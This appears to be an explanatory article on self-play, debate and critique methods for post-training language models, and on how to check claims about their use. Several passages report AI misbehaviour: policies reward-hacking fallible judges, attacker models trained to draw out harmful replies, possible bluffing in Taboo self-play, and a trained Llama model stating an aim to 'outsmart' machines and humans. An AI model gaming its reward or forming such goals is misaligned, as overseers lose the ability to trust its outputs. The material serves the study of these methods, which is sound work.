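# Self-play, debate and model-generated critique in training language models, and how claims about their use can be checked

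## What do self-play, debate and critique mean in training a language model?

Self-play, debate and model-generated critique are three ways to train a language model on signals that models produce. In self-play, a model learns by interacting with copies of itself. In debate, two models argue over an answer before a judge, whose verdict sets the reward. In critique, a model writes down the faults in an answer, and the developer uses that text to improve the answer or the model that produced it. Developers use these methods late in training, after the model has learned a great deal from ordinary text.

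### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it a vast amount of writing, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion weights, text prediction took about 47 of the 56 days of training.

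A model at this stage continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur in the writing it learned from. Everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate them. Olmo 3's reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, were trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Other developers' models generated much of the working in those examples.

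Training a model to imitate more answers can eventually stop improving it. When Ettinger and colleagues had a partly trained Olmo model imitate additional answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, its average score across a set of tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, worked better. When they paired the same Qwen answers with those of a much weaker model, the average rose to 72.9.

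Reinforcement learning (RL) does not use example answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The model in training, called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs, writes several answers to a prompt. Something assigns each answer a number, called the reward. An algorithm then changes the model's weights so that highly rewarded answers become more likely.

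Suppose the policy is asked how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It writes eight solutions, which differ because sampling involves chance. Two give the correct answer, 40. The other six give 31 because they subtract the multiples of 10 twice, once as multiples of 2 and once as multiples of 5. A checking program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. In the variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) that the Olmo team used, each solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average. The average here is 0.25, so the correct solutions get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The update makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight solutions were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would contribute nothing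 to the update. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

Most of the computing goes into generating answers. Olmo 3's reasoning models produced more than 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and the 32-billion-weight run used roughly five times as much computing to generate answers as to change weights. Some other RL algorithms add a value model, a network that predicts future reward. Papers often call this network a "critic", but it writes no criticism and is unrelated to critique in the sense used here.

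### Where the reward comes from

The loop runs the same way whatever produces the reward. The field's three main acronyms differ on exactly that point.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and then scores answers from the policy, the language model being trained. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an objective in which the policy maximises the average of r(x, y) minus β × KL. The term r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the policy before RL began, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

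Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the cost of human labels as the main motive. Developers can train a reward model on the AI's preferences, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, or have the AI score each answer directly during reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program scores the model's output. It compares the final number with a stored answer, or runs code the model wrote against a set of tests, and gives a fixed reward for success and nothing for failure.

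People use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Olmo 3's RL stage is called RLVR, and a program does check the answers for mathematics, code and precise instructions. For general chat, though, the reward is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model. Besta and colleagues reserve strict RLVR for automatic checks and would class that chat reward as a direct form of RLAIF. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, also sorts methods by whether a learned judge or a program does the scoring. The acronym in a technical report is therefore weak evidence about what the model trained on, and a reader has to look up the scorer for each kind of task.

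Programs can score only some of what language models write. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 56.4% for the share of language-model use that is open-ended, such as fiction, advice and brainstorming. Such requests have many acceptable answers, and an answer can meet one part of a request while failing another, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out. Nor can a program check whether a summary of a long document is faithful by comparing it with a stored answer. Human raters could judge this, but they are slow and cost more than models, which explains much of the demand for the methods described here.

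The usual explanation for how a model can teach itself something new is that judging is easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues tested this on short fiction by having a model write several stories for one prompt, compare every pair, and keep the story with the most wins. An outside model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to single drafts more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The margin grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. Because GPT-5.2 is also a language model, its preferences may reflect biases it shares with the models it judged. A second experiment gave much stronger evidence by using human readers. It used the smaller model's own comparisons as the reward in a reinforcement learning run, and the readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5%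 of the time.

### One question, three methods

Self-play comes in two forms. In the competitive form, two copies of the model, or the current model and an earlier version of it, attempt the question about numbers below 100, and the better solution earns the reward. In the other form, one copy, the task-setter, invents a question and another, the solver, tries to answer it. The task-setter also needs a reward, because otherwise it could keep producing trivial problems. In the SPADE system (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the task-setter also writes a hint and is rewarded according to how much the hint helps the solver. For the running example, the hint might be "count the multiples of 10 only once". The task-setter earns nothing for a problem that the solver gets right without the hint or wrong even with it.

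Debate adds a judge, whose verdict determines the reward each model receives. A generator writes the solution that ends in 31. A critic, which may be a second copy of the same model, argues that the multiples of 10 were removed twice. The judge then decides whether the solution stands. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample the judge's verdict eight times. If six of the eight favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other. They deliberately use a weaker model as the judge because they want to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models on work that the supervisor cannot reliably judge unaided.

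In critique, a model can make the same remark about the multiples of 10 without competing against another model. The generator then adds back the nine it left out and gets 40. The developer can fine-tune on the revised solution or use the written criticism to help determine a reward.

These terms overlap because they describe different aspects of a training run. The run by Kenton and colleagues is a debate, and it is also self-play because both debaters are the same model. The critic's turns are critiques, and the run counts as RLAIF because a language model gives the verdict.

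One model can play both debaters if it is given different prompts, one asking for a solution and another asking for an attack on it. Roughly half of each training batch comes from the policy as generator and half from the policy as critic, and both halves update one shared set of weights. Only the judge is a separate model, and it is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change during training. SPADE also uses a single model, as both task-setter and solver. Other projects train several models. Liu and colleagues mention R-Zero, which starts two models from the same base and updates them separately, and *SPELL* (2025) divides the whole field into multi-model and single-model self-play. "Multi-agent" training therefore involves several roles but not necessarily more than one model.

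### Certain winners and gamed rewards

Self-play comes from game-playing programs. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces it to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s. A famous later example is AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

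Those games have a definite result, which open-ended language tasks lack. The rules of chess determine who has won regardless of style, but no comparable rules determine which of two essays is better. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play work on language models has stayed in mathematics and code, where a program can determine the result. In other domains, a judge picks the winner, and a policy can learn to please the judge without getting better at the task.

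This is reward hacking, and the simplest case involves no language. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. The developers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, without finishing the race. On average, it scored 20 percent higher than human players. The program had learned to get a high score, which the developers were using as a stand-in for winning the race, but it could do so without finishing.

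Wang and colleagues argue that each kind of reward leaves a gap of this sort. A reward model trained on human choices may favour long, confident or flattering answers, and training with an AI judge passes on the errors that the judge fails to notice. Even the program that checks the number question leaves a gap, because it gives a solution that guesses 40 and invents the working the same reward as a careful count.

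When the judge is fallible, a policy's reward and its accuracy can diverge quickly. Kenton and colleagues ran ordinary RLAIF on mathematics problems, keeping the known answers out of training, and saw the policy's reward keep rising while its accuracy fell. They could detect the fall only because they had the answers. On a task with no answer key, the developer would see the reward rising and have no obvious way to tell when to stop training.

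### Training time and answer time

Models can also interact outside training. Many products now send a user's request to several agents that divide the work, check one another and merge the results. They do this when answering the request, after training has ended. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent "harness", the software that runs a model in a loop with tools and self-correction, does not change the model's weights.

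The fiction experiment used the same kind of comparison at answer time and in training. At answer time, the model wrote several stories and kept the one that won most of its own comparisons, which gave the reader a better story but did not change the model. In training, Motwani and colleagues used the win rates as rewards. Someone who sees only the finished product cannot tell from the comparisons whether this training took place. Running five agents on every request is therefore not evidence of multi-agent training. A model trained through thousands of debates may also answer users in a single pass, without other agents.

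### Three claims

Public discussion tends to conflate three claims about these methods: that a method works in research, that a company has experimented with it, and that a developer used it to train a released model. The debate paper by Kenton and colleagues is good evidence that debate training can help Gemini 2.5-generation models on mathematics problems. They did the work at Google DeepMind, so the paper also shows that the company has experimented with the method. But the model they trained was experimental, and the paper gives no reason to believe that any publicly released Gemini model was trained through debate.

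The use of critique in a released model's training doesn't show that critique helped, because a developer could include it without ever measuring its effect.

The Olmo 3 report is closer to the evidence needed for the claim about a released model, because it names the scorer for every kind of task and comes with the data and training logs. Its footnotes also describe two rewards that the team tried and did not find useful, one for solving puzzles and one for controlling the length of answers. The report doesn't list either among the scorers for the final model.

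## How does a model learn by competing with copies of itself?

A model that plays a copy of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, and the opponent improves whenever the model does. Researchers have built four kinds of contest on this idea, which differ mainly in what counts as winning. In self-play fine-tuning, an answer from a dataset always counts as better than the model's own. In board and word games, the rules determine the winner. In preference games, a judge picks the better of two answers. In safety training, an attacker wins by getting a harmful reply.

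### Self-play fine-tuning

In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started from a model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and reused the fine-tuning examples. In each round of their method, SPIN, the current model answers the prompts in the dataset. Training then produces a new model that favours the dataset's answers over its predecessor's, and this new model writes the answers that training disfavours in the next round.

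For a prompt x, let y be the dataset's answer and y′ the old model's answer. SPIN minimises the average of

ℓ( λ log [p_new(y|x) / p_old(y|x)] − λ log [p_new(y′|x) / p_old(y′|x)] ), where ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)).

Each logarithm measures how much more likely the new model makes an answer than the old model did. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′, the loss falls to about 0.22 (with λ = 1). A larger λ makes the model move less in each round.

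Learning stops when the old model's answers follow the same distribution as the dataset's. Because y and y′ then come from the same distribution, a change that widens the gap between them on some draws reverses it by as much on others, and the quantity inside ℓ averages zero. Since ℓ curves upward, a gap of −1 raises the loss more than a gap of +1 lowers it. No change can therefore bring the average loss below log 2, which is the loss if the new model stays the same as the old one. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that as long as the distributions differ, there is some λ for which the model can still improve.

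The dataset therefore limits how much the model can improve, whereas chess self-play has no such limit. Within that limit, SPIN improved the model more than further imitation of the same examples did. Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a model with 7 billion weights, using 50,000 prompts from its own fine-tuning data, and its average score on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero. Additional passes of ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. After two rounds of SPIN, the model scored higher than a related model that had been preference-tuned on about 62,000 pairs of answers rated by GPT-4.

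The winning answers come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues that OpenAI's models produced, although Chen and colleagues describe the answers as human. The experiment therefore shows a small model's output becoming more like a stronger model's. It is weaker evidence that a model can improve without outside help.

Two later analyses explain why SPIN can become unstable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, treat SPIN as a form of adversarial imitation learning, an older family of methods from robotics. In these methods, one player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the other learns behaviour that earns that reward. SPIN uses one network for both players, because the logarithms in its loss serve as the reward. This reward can grow without limit, and even when the dataset's answer is no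 better than the model's, training still pushes their rewards apart. Li and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the reward, which keeps it within fixed bounds, and report consistent gains over earlier self-play methods.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* addresses a problem that arises as the model's answers approach the dataset's. When the two answers are identical, the two logarithms cancel and the loss for that pair is log 2 whatever the weights are. Chen's proof concerns the average over all possible answers, but the loss on an individual pair like this does nothing to keep the model from changing. The paper proposes T-SPIN, which adds a third answer, written by the model as it was before the first round. Training also favors the current answer over this older one, so the loss still provides a training signal after the model's answers match the dataset's.

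The same paper identifies a second fault, which is that SPIN rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was in the previous round, while a model generates text according to how likely the answer is now. In the experiments, the dataset's answers came to earn higher rewards than the model's own but were less probable. T-SPIN drops that comparison and uses the current probability directly. Trained on a quarter of the examples, it matched or beat supervised fine-tuning on the full set.

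### Board games, poker and Taboo

Training a model on a game with rules doesn't require a dataset of winning answers. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker receives a secret word, such as "momentum", and tries to steer the conversation so that the defender says it without noticing. The attacker may not say the word. The defender has one guess at the word and wins if it is correct. A program decides the result by searching the text for the word and its variants.

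The winner's total reward is positive and the loser's is equally negative. Cheng and colleagues divide each total over the turns so that each turn counts 25% more than the one before, because they reason that later remarks affect the outcome more. Their method, SPAG, first trains the model to imitate games played by GPT-4, because the open models of the time could not reliably follow the rules. The model then plays against itself using a list of 50,000 words and trains on the winning side of each game. Also training on the losing moves, with negative rewards, could make the process unstable and damage the model's general ability.

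After three rounds of self-play, LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight tests, mostly of reasoning, had risen from 49.17 to 52.58. Imitating GPT-4's games alone raised it to 50.22, and imitation plus ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 51.20. The latter is the fairer baseline because SPAG also trains on ordinary fine-tuning data, so the gain from self-play is about 1.4 points. The same comparison on a 13-billion-weight model gives a gain of about one point. Self-play on two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, left the 7-billion-weight model slightly below where it had started. That suggests competition matters, although these games also cover a narrower range of topics.

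In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported much larger gains. They trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. A single model plays both sides, with a different prompt for each. Players receive a reward only when the game ends, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Training then reinforces or discourages every turn a player took according to that result.

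In some games one seat has an advantage, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. An update that simply rewards wins would mostly reward having the better seat. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the result for each seat in each game and subtracts it from each new result. If the first player has been averaging 0.4, a win in that seat counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, whose average is −0.4, a win counts as 1.4.

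This training included no mathematics problems. The table gives the models' average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, it also gives the averages for the same models trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
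| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Playing noughts and crosses surprisingly helps a model with competition mathematics, so Liu and colleagues looked for reasoning habits that might carry over. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, which is expected because they are more useful in poker than in algebra.

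Another possible explanation is that the games only get a model to write out its reasoning, which would help on almost any test. Some of SPIRAL's results support this. Kuhn poker alone took Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4, nearly as far as all three games together, and a three-card game seems unlikely to contain that much mathematics. The large gains also went to base models, which had not been through ordinary post-training, while the two post-trained models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. And when Liu and colleagues removed the seat averages, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning before its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

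Other results count against the simplest version of this explanation. With the seat averages in place, responses settled at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters while the model's reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%, so ever-longer answers are unlikely to be the cause. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not help, although the model still produced text and collected rewards. SPIRAL does not compare self-play with single-player puzzles that demand the same amount of written reasoning. Until someone makes that comparison, I would conclude only that self-play draws out useful reasoning in base models, and that how much competition itself contributes remains uncertain.

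Liu and colleagues argue for self-play by comparing it with training against fixed opponents. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did, apparently because it had learned to exploit one opponent's weaknesses. The self-play model won between 50% and 53% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that its opponent got harder to beat as the model improved. The test scores are better evidence for self-play, because a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against a recent copy.

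These models are all small, with 4 to 13 billion weights, and Liu and colleagues saw SPIRAL's gains level off with longer training. Self-play has since worked on a model with 30 billion weights in SPADE, but there Liu and colleagues had the model write its own training environments instead of playing a fixed set of games.

### Preference games

When no rules determine the winner, preference games use a judge. The judge is usually a preference model, a network that takes two answers to a prompt and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first.

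Ordinary RLHF turns such comparisons into a single score for each answer. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their scores. That forces preferences into a line: if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Groups of people need not behave this way, even when each person is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of readers rank three answers as follows:

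- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second group prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third group prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose two thirds of readers prefer response A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scoring of the three responses can match all these preferences, because they form a cycle. A policy that always gives A would lose two thirds of the time to one that always gives C, and policies that always give B or C can be beaten just as easily.

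If a policy gives each answer a third of the time, its chance of beating a rival that always gives A is 1/2 when it gives A, 1/3 when it gives B and 2/3 when it gives C. The average is exactly 1/2. The same holds against rivals that always give B or C, and against any mixture of the three answers. This is the equilibrium policy, the one that no rival beats more than half the time. In symbols, it is the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′).

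Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed this policy as the goal of training in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, and used a similar circular example to show how maximising a score differs. If the first group shrinks to 30% of readers and the other two grow to 35% each, C has the best average record. A policy that maximises a score then always gives C, even though 65% of readers prefer B to C. The equilibrium policy gives A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. Another small shift in the groups could switch the score-maximising policy to a different answer, while the equilibrium mixture would change only slightly.

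Finding the equilibrium by self-play is harder than defining it, because the policies can cycle. A policy that mostly gives A trains its successor to give C, which trains the next one to give B, which leads back to A. Each version beats the last without getting any closer to the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues note that with many standard algorithms, the average of all past policies converges, but the latest policy may keep cycling. This is a serious drawback for language models, since storing and running every past version takes a lot of memory and compute.

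"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" introduces Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the policy plays against a blend of itself and the model it started from. The paper includes a proof that, in a simplified setting where the policy is a table of probabilities, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, which also penalises moving away from the starting model.

On a summarisation task, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge, the best blend beat plain self-play 59% of the time and an RLHF model 60% of the time. Plain self-play was about level with the RLHF model. A policy trained only against the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but won only 15% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, which fits SPIRAL's finding about fixed opponents. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with RLHF is not fair because the two methods learned from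 different judges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges under certain conditions, but identifies a possible stability problem in it and proposes a more stable version.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, made the idea cheap enough for routine fine-tuning. In each round of their method, SPPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the model's typical answer. Training then minimises the square of

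log [π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] − (1/β) × (P(y beats π_old) − 1/2).

An answer that wins exactly half the time keeps its probability. With β = 1, an answer that wins 80% of the time has a target of 0.3, which means making it about 1.35 times as likely. Giving each answer its own target avoids a weakness of methods that only compare answers in pairs, which can widen the probability gap between a good answer and a bad one without making the good one more likely.

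Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts and a preference model with only 0.4 billion weights. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for answer length, the win rate of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights rose by more than 11 points to 28.53%, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights reached 38.77%.

The quality of the equilibrium depends on the judge that defines it. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that SPPO's preference model often gave one answer a near-certain chance of beating another that meant almost the same thing. SPPO uses these probabilities as exact training targets, so the policy learns from noise and can get worse over successive rounds. S-SPPO moves the probability closer to 50% as the answers become more alike. If two answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the judge gives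 one a 90% chance of winning, the corrected figure is 54%. With this correction and a second change that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, a Llama 3 model of the same size scored 47.46% on the length-corrected test.

### Attackers and defenders

In traditional safety training, testers look for requests that get a harmful reply out of a finished model, developers train the model to refuse them, and the testers start again. Self-play trains both sides at the same time. One copy of the model, the attacker, writes requests meant to draw out a harmful reply. Another copy, the defender, answers them, and a judge model decides whether the reply was safe. The attacker gains when the defender loses, so once an attack stops working, it earns no more rewards and the attacker has to find a new one.

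Mickel Liu, Liwei Jiang and colleagues built such a system, Self-RedTeam, in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025). They reported that its defender was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, than a defender trained against a fixed attacker. They also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, the judge model will rate the defender's reply to any attack in the game as safe. Training may not reach an equilibrium, because attack and defence can cycle as the three answers did, with the defender losing its ability to handle an old trick while it learns to handle a new one.

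A defender that refuses every request would never lose this game, so developers also have to reward helpful replies to harmless requests. Another concern is that the attacker and defender share one set of weights, so the model that learns to resist attacks also learns to write them. Cheng and colleagues raise a related concern about Taboo, where the attacker wins by leading the other player into a mistake. They did not establish whether their models had learned to bluff or cheat, and they urge developers to check self-trained models for such habits before using them.

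## How does a model learn from problems it sets itself?

A model can write its own training problems, with one copy as the task-setter and another as the solver. By contrast, self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs a dataset of good answers, and game-playing methods need games that people designed. How well a model learns from its own problems depends largely on where the correct answers come from and which problems earn the task-setter a reward.

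### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get the correct answers by running code. One model plays both roles, and every problem combines a short program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. A round of training has four steps:

1. The task-setter reads a few of its earlier problems, with an instruction to write something different, and produces a program and an input.
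2. Python runs the program. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, uses a package that could damage the computer, or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the problem.
3. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python marks each attempt.
4. A correct attempt earns the solver 1, a wrong one costs it 0.5, and a badly formatted one costs it 1. The share of correct attempts sets the task-setter's reward. One update then changes the weights that both roles share.

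Suppose the task-setter writes a program that counts the positive whole numbers below n divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and chooses 100 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 40. In a "deduction" problem, the solver gets the program and the input 100 and must predict the output. In an "abduction" problem, it gets the program and the output 40 and must find an input that produces it. Both 100 and 101 do, so Python runs the program on the solver's answer and checks that the output is 40. In an "induction" problem, the solver gets some input-output pairs (10 gives 4, 20 gives 8) and a short description, and must write the program. Python tests that program on further pairs withheld from the solver, so a program that just lists the known answers fails.

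### Which problems earn a reward

The task-setter's reward has to discourage both impossible and trivial problems. Let p be the share of attempts that succeed. In Absolute Zero, the task-setter's reward is 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, then subtracts a penalty for repetitive questions.

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
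|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The Absolute Zero formula favours the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally get right. Zhao and colleagues describe these as moderately difficult, but the reward is highest when only one attempt succeeds, and that success might be a lucky guess. R-Zero's formula favours problems that the solver gets right half the time. This even mix of right and wrong attempts is the most informative for an algorithm that compares attempts within a group.

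The two formulas also measure different things. R-Zero sets mathematics questions in words and has no program to work out the answers, so the solver answers each question ten times and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. Its p is therefore the share of attempts that give the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. In the counting question from the first section, six of the eight solutions gave 31 and two gave the true answer, 40. R-Zero would compute p as 6/8, give the task-setter 0.5, and then train the solver to answer 31.

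R-Zero trains its two models in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. In each round the task-setter writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains only on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. Huang and colleagues note that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, so the filter removes some bad questions along with the difficult ones. It can still keep a question whose most common answer is wrong. For example, a question with seven answers of 31 and three of 40 would pass even if 40 were correct.

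Training the task-setter mattered less in Absolute Zero than in R-Zero. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score from 39.8 to 46.8 by training it as both task-setter and solver. When they trained only the solver and left the task-setter's role to prompting, the score reached 45.4, so about four fifths of the gain came without any reward for good problems. According to the *R-Zero* project page, a 4-billion-weight model rose from 42.6 to 44.4 in mathematics on questions from an untrained task-setter, and to 48.1 after one round with a trained one. R-Zero has no interpreter to discard defective problems, which may be why it depends more on a good task-setter.

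### How much the models improved

Absolute Zero trains only on coding problems, but the largest gains were in mathematics. The table gives average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests, before and after training. The overall figure is the mean of the two averages.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
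| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-weight Absolute Zero model beat the previous best of its size, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points, even though Open-Reasoner-Zero had trained on 57,000 curated problems. But the two started from different models. When both started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.6 and Absolute Zero 46.8. A method that used curated problems also did better on Llama, by 1.3 points. Absolute Zero's clear win was on the coder model, where it scored 50.4 and the best rival in the comparison scored 44.3.

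Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the version its developer trained with ordinary post-training, scored 46.7 on the same tests. So training on self-set problems improved the plain 7-billion-weight model about as much as ordinary post-training did. That is impressive for a method that uses no supplied problems, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything ordinary post-training could not have taught it.

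Zhao and colleagues also found some worrying reasoning in the Llama model, which wrote in one answer that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Python checked only the final answers, so the training loop did not discourage such text. An isolated remark does not show that the model had acquired such a goal, but Zhao and colleagues present it as a reason to keep watching such systems.

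### Environments and optimisation problems

A model answers a coding puzzle once, but an agent that books travel or repairs software has to act many times and respond to what happens. Developers train such agents in environments, which are programs that simulate a task, and building these by hand is expensive. SPADE, the system whose task-setter also writes hints, has the model write the environments. Each is a Python program with one function that starts an episode and another that receives the agent's action and returns the result. In a word-guessing game, for example, the first function picks a secret word and the second reports which letters of a guess are right.

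The environment also contains the code that decides whether the solver has succeeded, so the task-setter has much more freedom than in Absolute Zero and more opportunity to get the scoring wrong. SPADE's hint-based reward catches some faults, because it gives nothing for an environment that always reports success or one that nobody can win. On its own, this reward would still favour a pure guessing game whose secret appears only in the hint, although a solver could learn nothing useful from it.

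Liu and colleagues also give the task-setter documents from a large pretraining corpus and a memory of earlier environments. With a model of 30 billion weights, SPADE beat the strongest method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. In a separate run on tool use, it raised scores by 5.7 points on a test of multi-step function calls and by 13.9 on a test of agent tasks. These results are better evidence than Absolute Zero's that the approach can help larger models and can help with tasks that resemble what agents do for users.

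*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to problems such as scheduling hospital staff or planning deliveries at the lowest cost. The task-setter writes a description of a problem in words, a mathematical formulation, and code to solve it. The solver is given only the description and has to produce the formulation and code itself. An established optimisation program, such as Gurobi, finds the best value for the task-setter's formulation, and the solver's reward depends partly on matching that value to within 1%.

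The task-setter's reward multiplies three factors: whether the problem has a solution, whether the accompanying code finds it, and how much structure the problem has. The last factor favours constraints that share variables, so that the solver cannot treat each one separately. This reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate, the kind that Absolute Zero and R-Zero use. Jiang and colleagues report that the trained model matches leading methods that used between 10,000 and 200,000 annotated examples. However, Gurobi cannot check that a problem's description matches its formulation. If the description gives a bakery 40 hours of oven time and the formulation gives it 400, a solver that reads the description correctly is marked wrong.

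### Starting from random weights

All these systems start from a model that has learned from human writing. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two networks whose weights are random. One, the generator, writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can carry out any computation given the right program. The machine runs each program and produces a sequence of bytes. The other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from those before it, as a language model trains to predict text.

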